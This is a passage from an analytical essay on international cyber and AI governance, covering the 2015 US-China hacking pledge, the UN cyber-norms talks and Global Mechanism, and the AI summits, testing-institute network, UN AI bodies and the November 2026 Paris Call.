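Comparing countries does little to show whether American pressure, the promise to Obama or the reorganisation caused the decline. If pressure or the promise was responsible, intrusions should have fallen mainly in the United States. FireEye reported a decline across the other 25 countries as well, which favours the reorganisation. But the same Chinese units worked on targets in many countries, so if American charges led a unit's commanders to shut down its operations, its intrusions in Germany and Japan would have stopped too.

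FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected, many of them at its own customers, so hackers who became more careful would have dropped out of the figures without stopping. The campaign charged in December 2018 included break-ins at companies that manage computer systems for other firms. One such break-in could give access to dozens of clients, so theft could have risen while the count fell. The figures also include intrusions of every kind, but the promise covered only theft for commercial advantage, so an analyst checking whether it was kept would have to know why the hackers wanted each file.

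Even better data would not show how much of the result to credit to the talks, because the talks and the pressure worked together. The threat of sanctions probably brought Meng to Washington. The negotiation then gave Beijing a way to avoid them, through a mutual text that admitted no guilt. If China would have ignored a promise with no threat behind it, and would have answered sanctions with its own had nobody offered a deal, then both the threat and the talks were necessary, and the result cannot be divided between them.

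American officials reported more theft as the trade war began in 2018, and this increase also has two possible explanations. One is that Beijing had less to lose by offending Washington. The other is that the military reform was complete by then and the Ministry of State Security had taken over much of the work, apparently with more skilled hackers.

The talks left a public standard based on the American distinction between spying for security and stealing for business, which Chinese officials had not accepted before 2015. Afterwards the United States could accuse China of breaking its word, and in November 2015 G20 leaders adopted similar language. The standard made the accusation easier for other governments to support, although it did not stop the theft.

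A comparable promise about AI would be harder to police. When a hacker steals a turbine design, the victim may notice, hire a security company and go to the authorities. Most of what outsiders know about the 2015 promise comes from investigations of such cases. If a government promised that its laboratories would test every powerful model before release and one laboratory skipped the test, nobody abroad would have a damaged network to examine, and the first sign of the violation might be an accident that the test was meant to prevent.

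## A forum for every state: the UN talks on cyber conduct

In June 2015, experts from 20 governments agreed at the United Nations on standards for state conduct in cyberspace. The standards were broader than the promise about commercial hacking that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made three months later. The 20 governments included the United States, China, Russia, France, Britain and Germany, according to Diplo's *OEWG and Cybersecurity Negotiations* (2025). All UN members have since accepted the standards. The talks that produced them have become a permanent body, the Global Mechanism, which held its first full session in July 2026. It deals with security in the use of information and communications technologies (ICTs), the UN's term for computers and the networks that connect them.

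### How consensus works

The UN cyber talks work by consensus, like the UN talks on autonomous weapons, so the chair adopts a text only if no state objects. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) calls this a de facto veto for every state. The UN General Assembly, by contrast, can pass a resolution by majority vote over any state's objections.

Agreeing on a text is harder when every UN member must accept it. Suppose, for illustration, that each state independently has a 99% chance of accepting a certain sentence. A group of 20 states would then all accept it 82% of the time, but all 193 UN members would accept it only 14% of the time. The real odds are better because governments negotiate in blocs and a good chair rewrites a sentence until the objections stop. But the rewriting usually makes the sentence vaguer or more voluntary.

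When every government has accepted a text, any of them can hold any other to it. Brazil can't do that with a promise made only between Washington and Beijing. Third countries matter because cyberattacks often pass through them. If hackers attack a port in Chile from hijacked servers in Malaysia, Chile needs Malaysia's help, which a hotline between great powers won't provide.

Two-country talks are better for confronting a rival about a particular operation. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that at a closed meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had made indirect remarks that the Americans took as an admission of hacking into US infrastructure. The Chinese officials would probably not have made those remarks in front of 190 other delegations.

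### From expert groups to a permanent body

Russia first brought the subject to the General Assembly in 1998. For the next two decades, small closed groups of governmental experts, chosen by the UN to represent different regions, did most of the work.

| Years | Body | Members | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–05 | Expert group | 15 states | No agreed report |
| 2009–10 | Expert group | 15 states | First report, recommending confidence-building measures |
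| 2012–13 | Expert group | 15 states | Agreement that international law applies in cyberspace |
| 2014–15 | Expert group | 20 states | Eleven norms |
| 2016–17 | Expert group | 25 states | No agreed report |
| 2019–21 | Expert group | 25 states | Detailed guidance on the norms |
| 2019–21 | Open-ended working group | All UN members | Endorsement of the norms by every member |
| 2021–25 | Second open-ended working group | All UN members | Contact directory, eight confidence-building measures |
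| From 2026 | Global Mechanism | All UN members | Permanent |

The 2015 norms are voluntary. Under three of them, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its computer emergency teams, or knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. Under the other eight, states should cooperate on security, weigh all the evidence before blaming anyone for an incident, help each other against criminals and terrorists, respect human rights online, protect their own infrastructure, answer requests for help, keep supply chains secure, and report software weaknesses responsibly.

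The next expert group failed in June 2017 because its members could not agree on how international law applies. The United States and its allies wanted the report to affirm that states may defend themselves against cyberattacks, that they may take countermeasures (otherwise unlawful acts done in response to another state's wrong), and that the laws of war cover cyber operations. Cuba's expert objected publicly that this would turn cyberspace into a theatre of military operations. The American expert, Michele Markoff, replied that governments unwilling to affirm these rules seemed to think they could act without limits. Both concerns about escalation were reasonable, because specifying which responses are lawful helps states predict each other but can also encourage them to retaliate.

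In 2018 the two sides took the dispute to the General Assembly. Russia proposed a working group open to all UN members, and the United States proposed another small expert group. The Assembly created both, and many countries voted for both. The two groups could have produced rival standards. Instead, the working group adopted a report in March 2021 endorsing the existing norms, and in May the expert group, which again included the United States, Russia and China, added guidance on applying them. Later that year Russia and the United States jointly sponsored a resolution welcoming both reports.

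The second working group ran from 2021 to July 2025 under Burhan Gafoor, Singapore's ambassador to the UN. Much of its later work was about what should follow it. The final agreement on one permanent body prevented a return to competing processes, as interface's *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity* points out.

### The Global Mechanism's first year

The General Assembly established the Global Mechanism in Resolution 80/16. Its mandate covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures, and capacity building (helping poorer countries acquire the skills and equipment to protect themselves). All members meet once a year, and every five years a conference reviews how the mechanism works. The mechanism has no inspectors or investigators and cannot punish anyone.

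Two thematic groups do the more detailed work between annual sessions. One deals with specific security problems, starting with the effects of emerging threats on critical infrastructure, and the other deals with capacity building. Their first meetings are due to take place from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

At the organisational session on 30 and 31 March, delegates elected Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador as chair by acclamation, though Russia complained about the procedure leading up to the vote, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* (2026). Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments* reports that López then said she would appoint the leaders of the thematic groups, and that several delegations objected.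 The session ended without settling the dispute over appointments.

By the first full session, from 20 to 24 July, López had chosen Australia and Egypt to lead the group on security problems, and Malaysia and the Netherlands to lead the one on capacity building. Most delegations welcomed the choice, but Nicaragua and Venezuela argued that all members should have elected the leaders or approved them by explicit consensus, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026) by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The dispute matters because the leaders help choose the questions and the outside experts, and because members will find it hard to refuse next year whatever they accept this year.

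The oldest dispute is whether the voluntary norms are enough. Russia again called for legally binding agreements at the July session, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian association that took part. Cuba also called for binding rules. The United States and the European countries have long argued that states should first carry out what they have already agreed. China presented a paper on "digital sovereignty", according to the Hindi service of China Radio International, extending its older argument that each state should govern its own part of the internet.

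Russia's position is weakened because many governments accuse it of breaking the norms it has already accepted. A treaty could in principle define violations and consequences more exactly than the norms do. Verification is a harder problem, because a government can hide an intrusion tool on a memory stick. Violations of a binding ban would be slow to detect, the same problem that makes promises between rivals fragile, and a state that observed the ban could lose by doing so.

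Members also disagree about how much the Mechanism should deal with AI. In July, several delegations described how AI finds software weaknesses faster and lets less skilled attackers do more damage, while others warned against duplicating separate UN talks on AI. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role In Competitive Global Disorder* reports that the United States and Israel had opposed going into detail about AI threats in the previous working group, arguing that this fell outside its mandate. López also co-chairs the UN's new dialogue on AI governance, which may help her coordinate the two sets of talks.

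The new body's permanence has both a drawback and a benefit. EU Cyber Direct argues that the earlier working groups reached agreements largely because their mandates were about to expire, and that a permanent forum lacks this pressure. A delegation that dislikes a text in July 2026 can wait until July 2027. But delegates no longer have to spend much of their time negotiating over whether they will meet again.

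### What states agreed to reveal, and what they refused

Between 2022 and 2025 the members agreed on eight voluntary confidence-building measures. They asked states to name contacts for a global directory, hold talks, share strategies and laws, and organise exercises. They also encouraged training, exchanges about capacity building, advice on protecting infrastructure, and partnerships with companies.

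In *Confidence-building measures*, Dominioni (2026) traced these negotiations through the delegations' statements. Proposals gained support when they let each government decide what to reveal, and usually failed otherwise.

| Subject | What states accepted | What did not gain enough support |
|---|---|---|
| Messages between contacts | An optional template | A mandatory template |
| Openness | Voluntary sharing of strategies and laws | Openness about cyber capabilities |
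| Language | Voluntary sharing of national definitions | A common glossary |
| Blame for attacks | No common procedure | A council to attribute attacks |
| Companies | Encouragement of partnerships | Private-sector contacts with a formal role |

The refusals are understandable, since a state that lists its cyber weapons helps its rivals defend against them, and a council that attributes attacks might blame one of its own members. But openness about capabilities and trusted findings about attacks would do the most to correct a rival's misreading. A published cyber strategy may help a little, though a government can leave out its most alarming plans.

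The failure to agree on a glossary is more surprising because it would have required no military concessions. Some delegations thought drafting one would take too long and fail. They may have been right, since definitions carry political claims. Russia and China speak of "information security", which can cover the spread of hostile ideas. Western governments want to discuss attacks on computers and fear that the broader term would justify censorship.

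### The directory of contact points

The most practical result of the talks is a directory of officials whom other governments can contact about a cyber incident. Experts suggested something like it in 2013. The members agreed to create it in 2022 and opened it on 9 May 2024. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs runs it as an online portal. Each government can list a diplomatic contact, usually in the foreign ministry, and a technical contact, usually in its computer emergency team.

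Suppose that servers in Uruguay are disrupting a hospital in Ghana. An official in Accra looks up the Uruguayan contacts and sends them the time of the attack, the addresses of the servers and a request for help. The diplomatic contact in Montevideo acknowledges the message and passes it to the technical team, which finds the company renting out the servers and answers its Ghanaian counterpart directly. UNODA supplies the contact details but does not investigate the incident or judge who is right. Uruguay can decline to share anything because the arrangement is voluntary.

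When the directory launched, 92 states had named contacts. By October 2025 the number had passed 120, or a little over 60% of UN members, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025). Some of the remaining governments may have no suitable official to name.

UNODA first tested the directory in June 2024 with a "ping test". It emailed the listed contacts and asked them to confirm receipt within 24 hours. Most states took part, according to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states*. In March 2025, UNODA, UNIDIR and the UN's telecommunications agency ran the first simulation exercise. Such tests are worth repeating because officials change jobs and contact lists go out of date, as UNIDIR's *Operationalizing Directory Points of Contact Cyber Confidence Building* (2023) found in similar directories.

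A ping test shows that someone reads the mailbox, but not that this person could get an answer from an intelligence service at three in the morning or would be allowed to pass it on. Twenty-four hours is also slow for a hospital that cannot admit patients. The operators of the Washington-Moscow link tested their line every hour. According to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, a machine-made transcript, Argentina's delegate said at the July session that success would depend both on regular tests like this and on whether governments trust the directory enough to use it when they need it. No government appears to have publicly credited the directory with calming a crisis.

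Small states worry about the workload. Vanuatu's delegate said the same handful of officials must look after the UN directory, a separate cybercrime network, regional arrangements, and contacts between technical teams. Australia's delegate warned against overwhelming the listed contacts or creating unreasonable expectations of a reply, but did not accuse any country of doing so. A rival could use the directory to harass a government by sending it dozens of vague complaints and then denouncing it for ignoring them. If governments then treat every message as propaganda, they may miss a real warning.

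The European Union considers the directory most valuable where two governments have no other contact, according to CADE's *EU outlines priorities for confidence-building measures at UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity*. By that reasoning, it will help Ghana and Uruguay more than the United States and China, which already have several channels. Those channels have mostly failed because one side refused to answer, a problem the directory does not solve.

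### One objection keeps an organisation out

Companies own most of the networks under discussion, and researchers and security firms often discover attacks before governments do. The members have promised to involve such groups in a "systematic, sustained and substantive manner". But a single state can keep an organisation out of the formal sessions by objecting, without giving a reason. The chair can spend up to three months trying to change that state's mind. Organisations that already have consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council, a general form of UN accreditation, are not subject to these objections.

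States have used the rule more with each new body. In 2022, they blocked 32 of the 86 organisations (37%) that applied to the second working group, according to Digital Watch's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns*. Those blocked included Microsoft and the World Economic Forum. In 2026, states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations (54%) that applied to the Global Mechanism. Russia alone objected to 43, according to *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026). Hakmeh and Kaspar both work with organisations on the blocked list.

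Russia is not the only country to have used the rule this way. In SC Media's *Major tech groups, nonprofits iced out of UN working group*, an expert whose institute was blocked in 2022 said that Russia and Ukraine had cast most of that year's vetoes. Russia mostly excluded Western organisations, and Ukraine excluded organisations based in Russia or close to it. Defenders of the rule say that every member agreed to it and that it keeps the talks from becoming politicised. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the pattern of objections in 2022.

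The effects were visible in July, when López gave accredited organisations an afternoon to speak. Fourteen had asked to speak, including FIRST, an association of 874 incident response teams in 118 countries, and the body that coordinates internet domain names. The Moscow State Institute of International Relations also attended and argued for binding agreements. Canada's delegate regretted the absence of groups from Mexico, Brazil, Peru, Panama, Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

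Blocked groups can still publish, hold events nearby and brief friendly delegations. In the same debate, Germany's delegate recommended a survey by interface, a think tank that could not attend to present it. Companies can also make cyber pledges outside the UN. Hakmeh and Kaspar argue that the rule hurts poorer countries most, because a rich government can consult its own companies before the talks. This seems right, since Malawi might need a UN meeting to hear from Microsoft and the United States does not.

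The thematic groups may offer a way around the rule, since they are informal and members agreed that experts should take part. Some members think an informal group can hear from organisations that the plenary has excluded, while others want the same restrictions to apply everywhere. The December meetings will be the first real test.

### Have the norms restrained anyone?

The norm in the 2015 report most relevant to escalation is that a state should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure, or impair the services it provides, in breach of international law. On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine.

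| When | Target | State that other governments blamed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Ukrainian electricity companies | Russia | Hours without power |
| May 2017 | Computers worldwide, including British hospitals (WannaCry) | North Korea | Thousands of cancelled medical appointments |
| June 2017 | Ukrainian businesses and agencies, then companies worldwide (NotPetya) | Russia | More than $10 billion in damage, by a White House estimate |
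| February 2022 | The Viasat satellite network | Russia | Lost connections in Ukraine and across Europe as the invasion began |
| Disclosed in 2023 | American energy, water, transport and communications networks (Volt Typhoon) | China | Hidden access, with no known disruption |

The accused governments have denied responsibility. But Russia and China both had experts in the group that wrote the norm, so if the attributions are right, ignorance of the norm cannot explain the breaches.

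The Chinese case is legally different from the others because an intruder who gains access to a water company's network and waits has not damaged anything, so the intrusion does not clearly break the norm. The United States may have done much the same. The New York Times reported in 2019 that American operators had placed disabling code in Russia's electricity grid, though President Trump denied the report. The norm therefore does little to stop rivals from keeping secret access to each other's grids.

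A norm can have an effect despite a few serious breaches, as laws against theft do despite burglaries. Outsiders cannot count the attacks that governments considered and dropped. None of the great powers is publicly known to have caused a large blackout in another. This restraint could reflect a norm, but fear of retaliation fits the record better. Russia's most damaging known attacks began in Ukraine, which had much less power to retaliate than the United States. A norm that governments obeyed for its own sake should have protected weak countries too.

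### Using the norms to protest

Supporters reply that norms work mostly after a violation, by giving governments a shared standard for naming the culprit and protesting together. The European Union used them this way in July 2021, when it complained of hacking from Chinese territory and said this contradicted norms that all UN members had endorsed. In May 2022 it blamed Russia for the Viasat attack and appealed to standards that Russia had accepted. Without the UN texts, Russia could more easily have dismissed the complaint as Western governments enforcing their own rules.

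Smaller countries have also joined in. Tonga's delegate told the July session that a 2025 attack on the country's health system had led to a joint public attribution with Australia and New Zealand. But the delegate credited relationships the countries had built before the attack, many of them through a regional Pacific network, so the case is better evidence that regular contact helps than that the norms do.

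The talks have also led governments to state their legal views in public. Switzerland's delegate counted more than 36 national positions and two regional ones on how international law applies to cyberspace. Publishing a position makes it harder for a government to defend an operation that violates it, and helps other governments predict what that government would treat as an attack.

There is much less evidence that protests change behaviour. After the 2015 blackout, hackers cut power in Kyiv in December 2016. In 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over these and other attacks, and the security company Mandiant later found that the same Russian unit had helped cause another Ukrainian outage in October 2022. By then Russia was also bombing power stations, so the last attack is weak evidence about cyber norms in particular. Most governments that join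 public protests are American allies and might have protested without a UN text. The norms have probably made these protests quicker to write and harder to dismiss, but it is doubtful that they have prevented many attacks.

### Why the talks survived the invasion of Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the working group met a month later. The United States, the European Union, Ukraine and others condemned Russia, and some said it could not be a trusted partner in talks about responsible conduct, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG 2021-2025* (2022). Belarus, China, Cuba and Nicaragua did not join them. Yet the group agreed on a report that summer and another in each of the next three years.

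One reason the working group survived is that states could not easily leave it or expel one another. It belonged to the General Assembly, where Russia has a seat. If Western delegations had walked out, Russia and China would have written the texts with the remaining states. Russia also had a reason to keep the group alive because it had campaigned for one open to all UN members, and this reason grew stronger once it lost access to other meetings over its invasion of Ukraine.

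Most members were not parties to the war and wanted something from the talks. African, Caribbean and Pacific delegations asked for training and equipment, and the talks gave them a say they had rarely had in the small expert groups. They would probably have blamed any great power that ended the process.

Dominioni argues that Gafoor and the members also kept consensus by concentrating early on the contact directory, which almost everybody could accept. Russia and its critics could discuss practical matters, such as who should answer an email, while they disagreed about the war. Once states had agreed on the directory in principle, proposals for tests and exercises that had met resistance on their own became easier to accept as ways of making it work.

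To reach consensus, the talks mostly avoided the conduct that divided their members. The reports name no violator and add no norms to the eleven of 2015. The invasion probably made it harder to go further, but consensus among states with opposed interests had been producing cautious texts for years. The reports of 2021, agreed before the invasion, also mostly repeated and explained older commitments, and the expert group of 2017 had failed because of the dispute over international law.

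A collapse of the talks would have hurt smaller countries most, because they would have lost the directory, the training and a place to complain. The great powers would still have had their own channels and their hackers. Relations between them would have suffered less, because the talks had placed few new limits on what they do to each other's networks.

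## Who is admitted: AI summits, clubs and UN bodies

Every UN member has a seat in the cyber talks and can block a text it dislikes. AI has no single forum like that. Governments have instead set up summits, clubs and expert bodies, and the organisers of each have had to decide whether to admit rivals. Wide membership brings rivals together but tends to weaken any agreement they reach. A club of like-minded states can agree on more, but the states outside may see it as a hostile bloc and set up their own forum.

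### Breadth against depth

Suppose, with invented figures, that AI safety rules range from 0 (no rules) to 10 (very strict), and that a text adopted by consensus can be only as strict as the most reluctant member will accept. State A does 45% of the world's advanced AI development and would accept at most level 2. State B does 35% and would accept at most level 4. Three smaller states share the remaining 20% and would accept at most level 7. Multiplying a text's strictness by the share of development it covers gives a rough measure of what it achieves.

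| Members | Strictest possible text | Share covered | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 2 | 100% | 2.0 |
| All but A | 4 | 55% | 2.2 |
| The three smaller states | 7 | 20% | 1.4 |

The strictest text achieves the least because it covers so little of the development. Leaving out only A helps slightly, but if B is A's rival, B may accept level 4 only if A is bound too. If A's absence lowers B's limit to 3, the product for the four falls to 1.65, and keeping A would have been better.

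Political scientists disagree about how general this trade-off between breadth and depth is. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1998, in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, that a club should start with its keenest members and admit the others later, when they are ready for a higher standard. Gilligan showed in 2004 that the trade-off arises only if every member must adopt the same policy. If members can take on different obligations, a reluctant member need not hold the rest back.

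AI rules already differ in this way. Turbov compares how regional bodies try to make AI decisions open to challenge. The Asia-Pacific economies in APEC rely on officials to authorise a system before use, the Southeast Asian states in ASEAN want citizens told when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense locally. Turbov argues that governments could accept each other's methods as equivalent without writing a single rule for all of them. That may work for loan decisions in Jakarta or Nairobi. It is less likely to work for a pledge between rivals to hold back dangerous models, because each would suspect that the other's method was less strict.

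### Many bodies and no head

Scholars use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping bodies, none of which has authority over the others. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of climate change, where a UN convention, a scientific panel, several funds and the G20 each do part of the work. A regime complex lets organisers choose each body's members to suit its task, so a small group can compare tests while the UN discusses poorer countries' access to AI.

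Splitting a subject among several forums also makes forum shopping easier. A government that expects to lose an argument in one body can take the subject to a friendlier one or create a new one. Carnegie warns that the United States and China are especially likely to do this, and considers cyberspace a cautionary example of how far such splitting can go.

| Forum | Members | United States and China | Output | Binding? |
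|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits, 2023–2026 | Invited governments, companies and researchers | Both endorsed the 2023 and 2026 texts; only China endorsed the 2025 one | Declarations | No |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU at its launch in 2024 | United States in, China out | Shared tests and methods | No |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | Experts from both; the US government voted against the appointments | Scientific reports | No |
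| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members | China supports it; the United States rejects a UN role in governing AI | Mainly a summary by the co-chairs | No |
| China's world AI cooperation organisation | Open in principle; aimed mostly at developing countries | China leads; the United States is outside | Still taking shape | Unsettled |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies on the longer list | Neither signed | Declaration | No |
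| REAIM summits on military AI | Invited governments, companies and researchers | Both endorsed in 2023, neither in 2026 | Principles | No |
| Geneva talks on autonomous weapons | 128 states | Both in | A text due by 2028 | Undecided |

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It invited China, over the objections of some British politicians, including the former prime minister Liz Truss. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", on purpose or by accident. Carnegie called the decision to include China prudent.

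On the second day, however, a smaller group of governments met the leading AI companies without China and agreed to work together on testing new models. The organisers had found a way around the trade-off by combining a broad declaration for all participants with a practical arrangement for friendly governments. But this meant that the rivals agreed on a description of the danger without working together to address it.

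Later summits had trouble getting broad support even for a declaration. In Seoul in May 2024, China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign their statement. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a non-binding text on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. In his speech there, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation. The British government objected that the text was too vague about global governance and contained too little on national security.

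At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that consisted largely of voluntary initiatives. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said during the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The American endorsement was consistent with that position because the declaration did not establish any governance.

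The summits only loosely fit the idea of a trade-off between broad membership and frank wording. Both rivals joined the Bletchley and New Delhi texts, but the Bletchley text was franker about danger. Between the two summits, the American government changed, and so did the host's priorities, since India wanted to discuss spreading the benefits of AI. Who governs in Washington may affect the wording more than the number of participants does.

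### The network China was not asked to join

After the Bletchley summit, several governments set up public institutes to test advanced AI models. In November 2024, institutes and offices from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU held their first meeting as a network in San Francisco. They did not invite China to join. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that reflects the Trump administration's dislike of the word "safety".

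In their first joint exercise, members tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1, for general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. They wanted to learn how differences in testing method change a score. If two institutes report different results for the same model, a government needs to know whether the difference comes from the model or the test.

The best argument for keeping China out is that a good test of a dangerous ability, such as hacking, is also a guide to that ability, so members can share the test more safely with an ally than with a rival's military. Small groups also work faster, and testers speak more freely when they don't expect other participants to pass their remarks to an intelligence service.

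This argument applies to only part of the network's work. An exercise on general knowledge in several languages reveals nothing dangerous. Chinese developers release some of the most widely used open models, so an institute that wants to compare results on those models would benefit from talking to people who test them in Shanghai.

China responded to the network by creating a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together Chinese laboratories and universities. The association presented itself to foreign experts at the Paris summit in February 2025, and its purpose is partly to give foreign institutes a Chinese body to talk to. So far, exclusion from the testing network has led China to do something closer to seeking membership than setting up a rival.

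### The UN panel, the Dialogue and an American no

The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create two bodies on non-military AI, both open to all member states. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, with no more than two from any country, who assess what researchers know about AI's opportunities and risks. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and others together once a year.

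The Dialogue's design avoids some of the problems of the UN cyber talks. Its co-chairs write the summary of the discussion, so a single delegation can't block it. But a government that disagrees with the summary can ignore it.

The Dialogue and the panel are most valuable to countries that no club has invited. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that seven countries belonged to all seven of the major non-UN AI governance initiatives it examined, while 118 belonged to none. Countries in the second group often want basic help. At the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, officials launched a tool to help governments write national AI strategies. They started with Lesotho, where the first problem is getting access to computing power when energy and water are scarce.

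The US government had a place in both bodies but did not want it. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach, although two of its members were American. A forum can therefore admit a rival or a superpower without gaining its cooperation.

Trump repeated the objection at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but accepted that the technology has harmful elements that need careful management. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. In July, he had appealed more broadly in Shanghai for shared rules and technical standards.

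Four days after Trump's remarks, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it. A year might be enough to agree on a statement of principles, but oversight is much harder because most of the laboratories that would need it are in the United States and China, and the US government has already rejected the idea.

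A framework without the United States could still give 118 countries a say, and American companies that want to sell abroad might follow parts of it. But it could not slow a race between Washington and Beijing, and American officials would probably cite any restraint it placed on others as an advantage for American firms.

### Does leaving China out create a rival forum?

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, and the city is its likely headquarters. China describes the organisation as a way to share AI more fairly with developing countries and to coordinate rules. Three days before the proposal, the Trump administration had published an AI plan that called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

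Its appeal became clearer at the next year's conference. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships there with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South. It also reports that Chinese commentators thought this success had alarmed Washington into seeking talks, though they had an obvious interest in thinking so. Signing a partnership is also easy, particularly for a government that hopes to receive equipment or training and can sign one with the United States as well.

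China seems to want a forum it leads whether or not it has a seat in other people's. It proposed its organisation eight months after the institutes met without it in San Francisco, which fits the idea that exclusion leads to rival forums. But Xi had announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, China's first big attempt to lead on the subject, in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, to which Britain had already invited China. By the time Li made his proposal, China was also taking part in the UN's AI talks and had signed the Paris summit text.

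Space exploration has a similar history. In 2011 the US Congress barred NASA from most direct cooperation with China, which had no part in the International Space Station. China launched the first module of its own station in 2021. Chinese leaders had approved plans for a station in 1992, so the idea predates the ban, although people often present the station as a result of it. The ban may have removed an alternative to building a station and strengthened the case for funding one.

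Exclusion more plausibly affects the countries China recruits. Zambia has little use for a club that compares tests of frontier models, and the clubs have not offered it much else. China therefore has few competitors when it proposes an organisation that promises access and a vote. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, accuses Washington of seeking global AI rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage. That accusation is more persuasive in a country that belongs to none of the bodies that write the rules. So a club that wanted to slow the growth of a Chinese alternative would do better to admit more developing countries than to admit China.

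A club can influence a rival it leaves out. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven Western-aligned governments formed in 1987, sets limits on exports of missiles and their parts. China was not a member, but under pressure from American sanctions it promised in the early 1990s to follow the guidelines, and in 2002 it published similar export controls. It applied to join in 2004, but the members did not admit it. American officials have continued to accuse Chinese companies of selling missile technology. China adopted much of the club's standard but did not fully comply with it, and even adoption took sanctions, which are themselves a form of escalation.

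AI shows signs of the same thing without any such pressure. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) finds that many countries' rules reflect similar worries about AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It also notes that South Korean rules, a Chinese technical framework and a draft American bill all identify the most powerful models by a threshold of around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used in training. The article promotes a proposed global agreement, so it may make scattered texts sound more alike than they are.

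If rivals adopt similar thresholds separately, exclusion does less harm than it seems to, at least for definitions. It does more harm when handling incidents, because a club can't provide a contact or a shared definition for a country outside it. The US-China AI dialogue and incident channel may provide some of what is missing, once they are working.

Who should be admitted therefore depends on what members will exchange. Tests that also serve as instructions should be shared only within a small group. Incident definitions, contact lists and general findings about how models fail are much less useful if a rival is left out, and they contain little worth stealing. The institutes' network has so far treated both kinds of information as for members only.

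### The Paris Call of November 2026

French President Emmanuel Macron tried to create a club that anyone could join. On 9 November 2026 he gathered about 50 leaders, company heads and experts, in Paris and by video, and produced a Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It is unrelated to the 2018 Paris Call, which concerned cyberspace.

Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signers: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, with ten companies and four research or civil society groups. It says the text was still open to endorsement. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) had added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and it listed nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer listed.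 The wording also changed, with "verification" among the urgent priorities in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch copy, but not in the Canadian one.

The United States did not sign the Paris Call, although Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussion, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Since the text was open, they seem to have chosen not to sign rather than been excluded.

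The signers promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models and agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a shared public collection. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training. The signers also want to agree on how to classify incidents and to warn each other about serious ones.

This is more specific than the New Delhi declaration, as one would expect from nine governments instead of more than eighty. It is still weak where strict terms would burden the signers most. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and on incidents the signers will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc reports that the French group CeSIA complained that the text is too weak, and it sets no shared limits on risk. Leaving out both superpowers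 did not produce strict rules. France and Canada want AI industries of their own, and the companies also had to agree to the wording.

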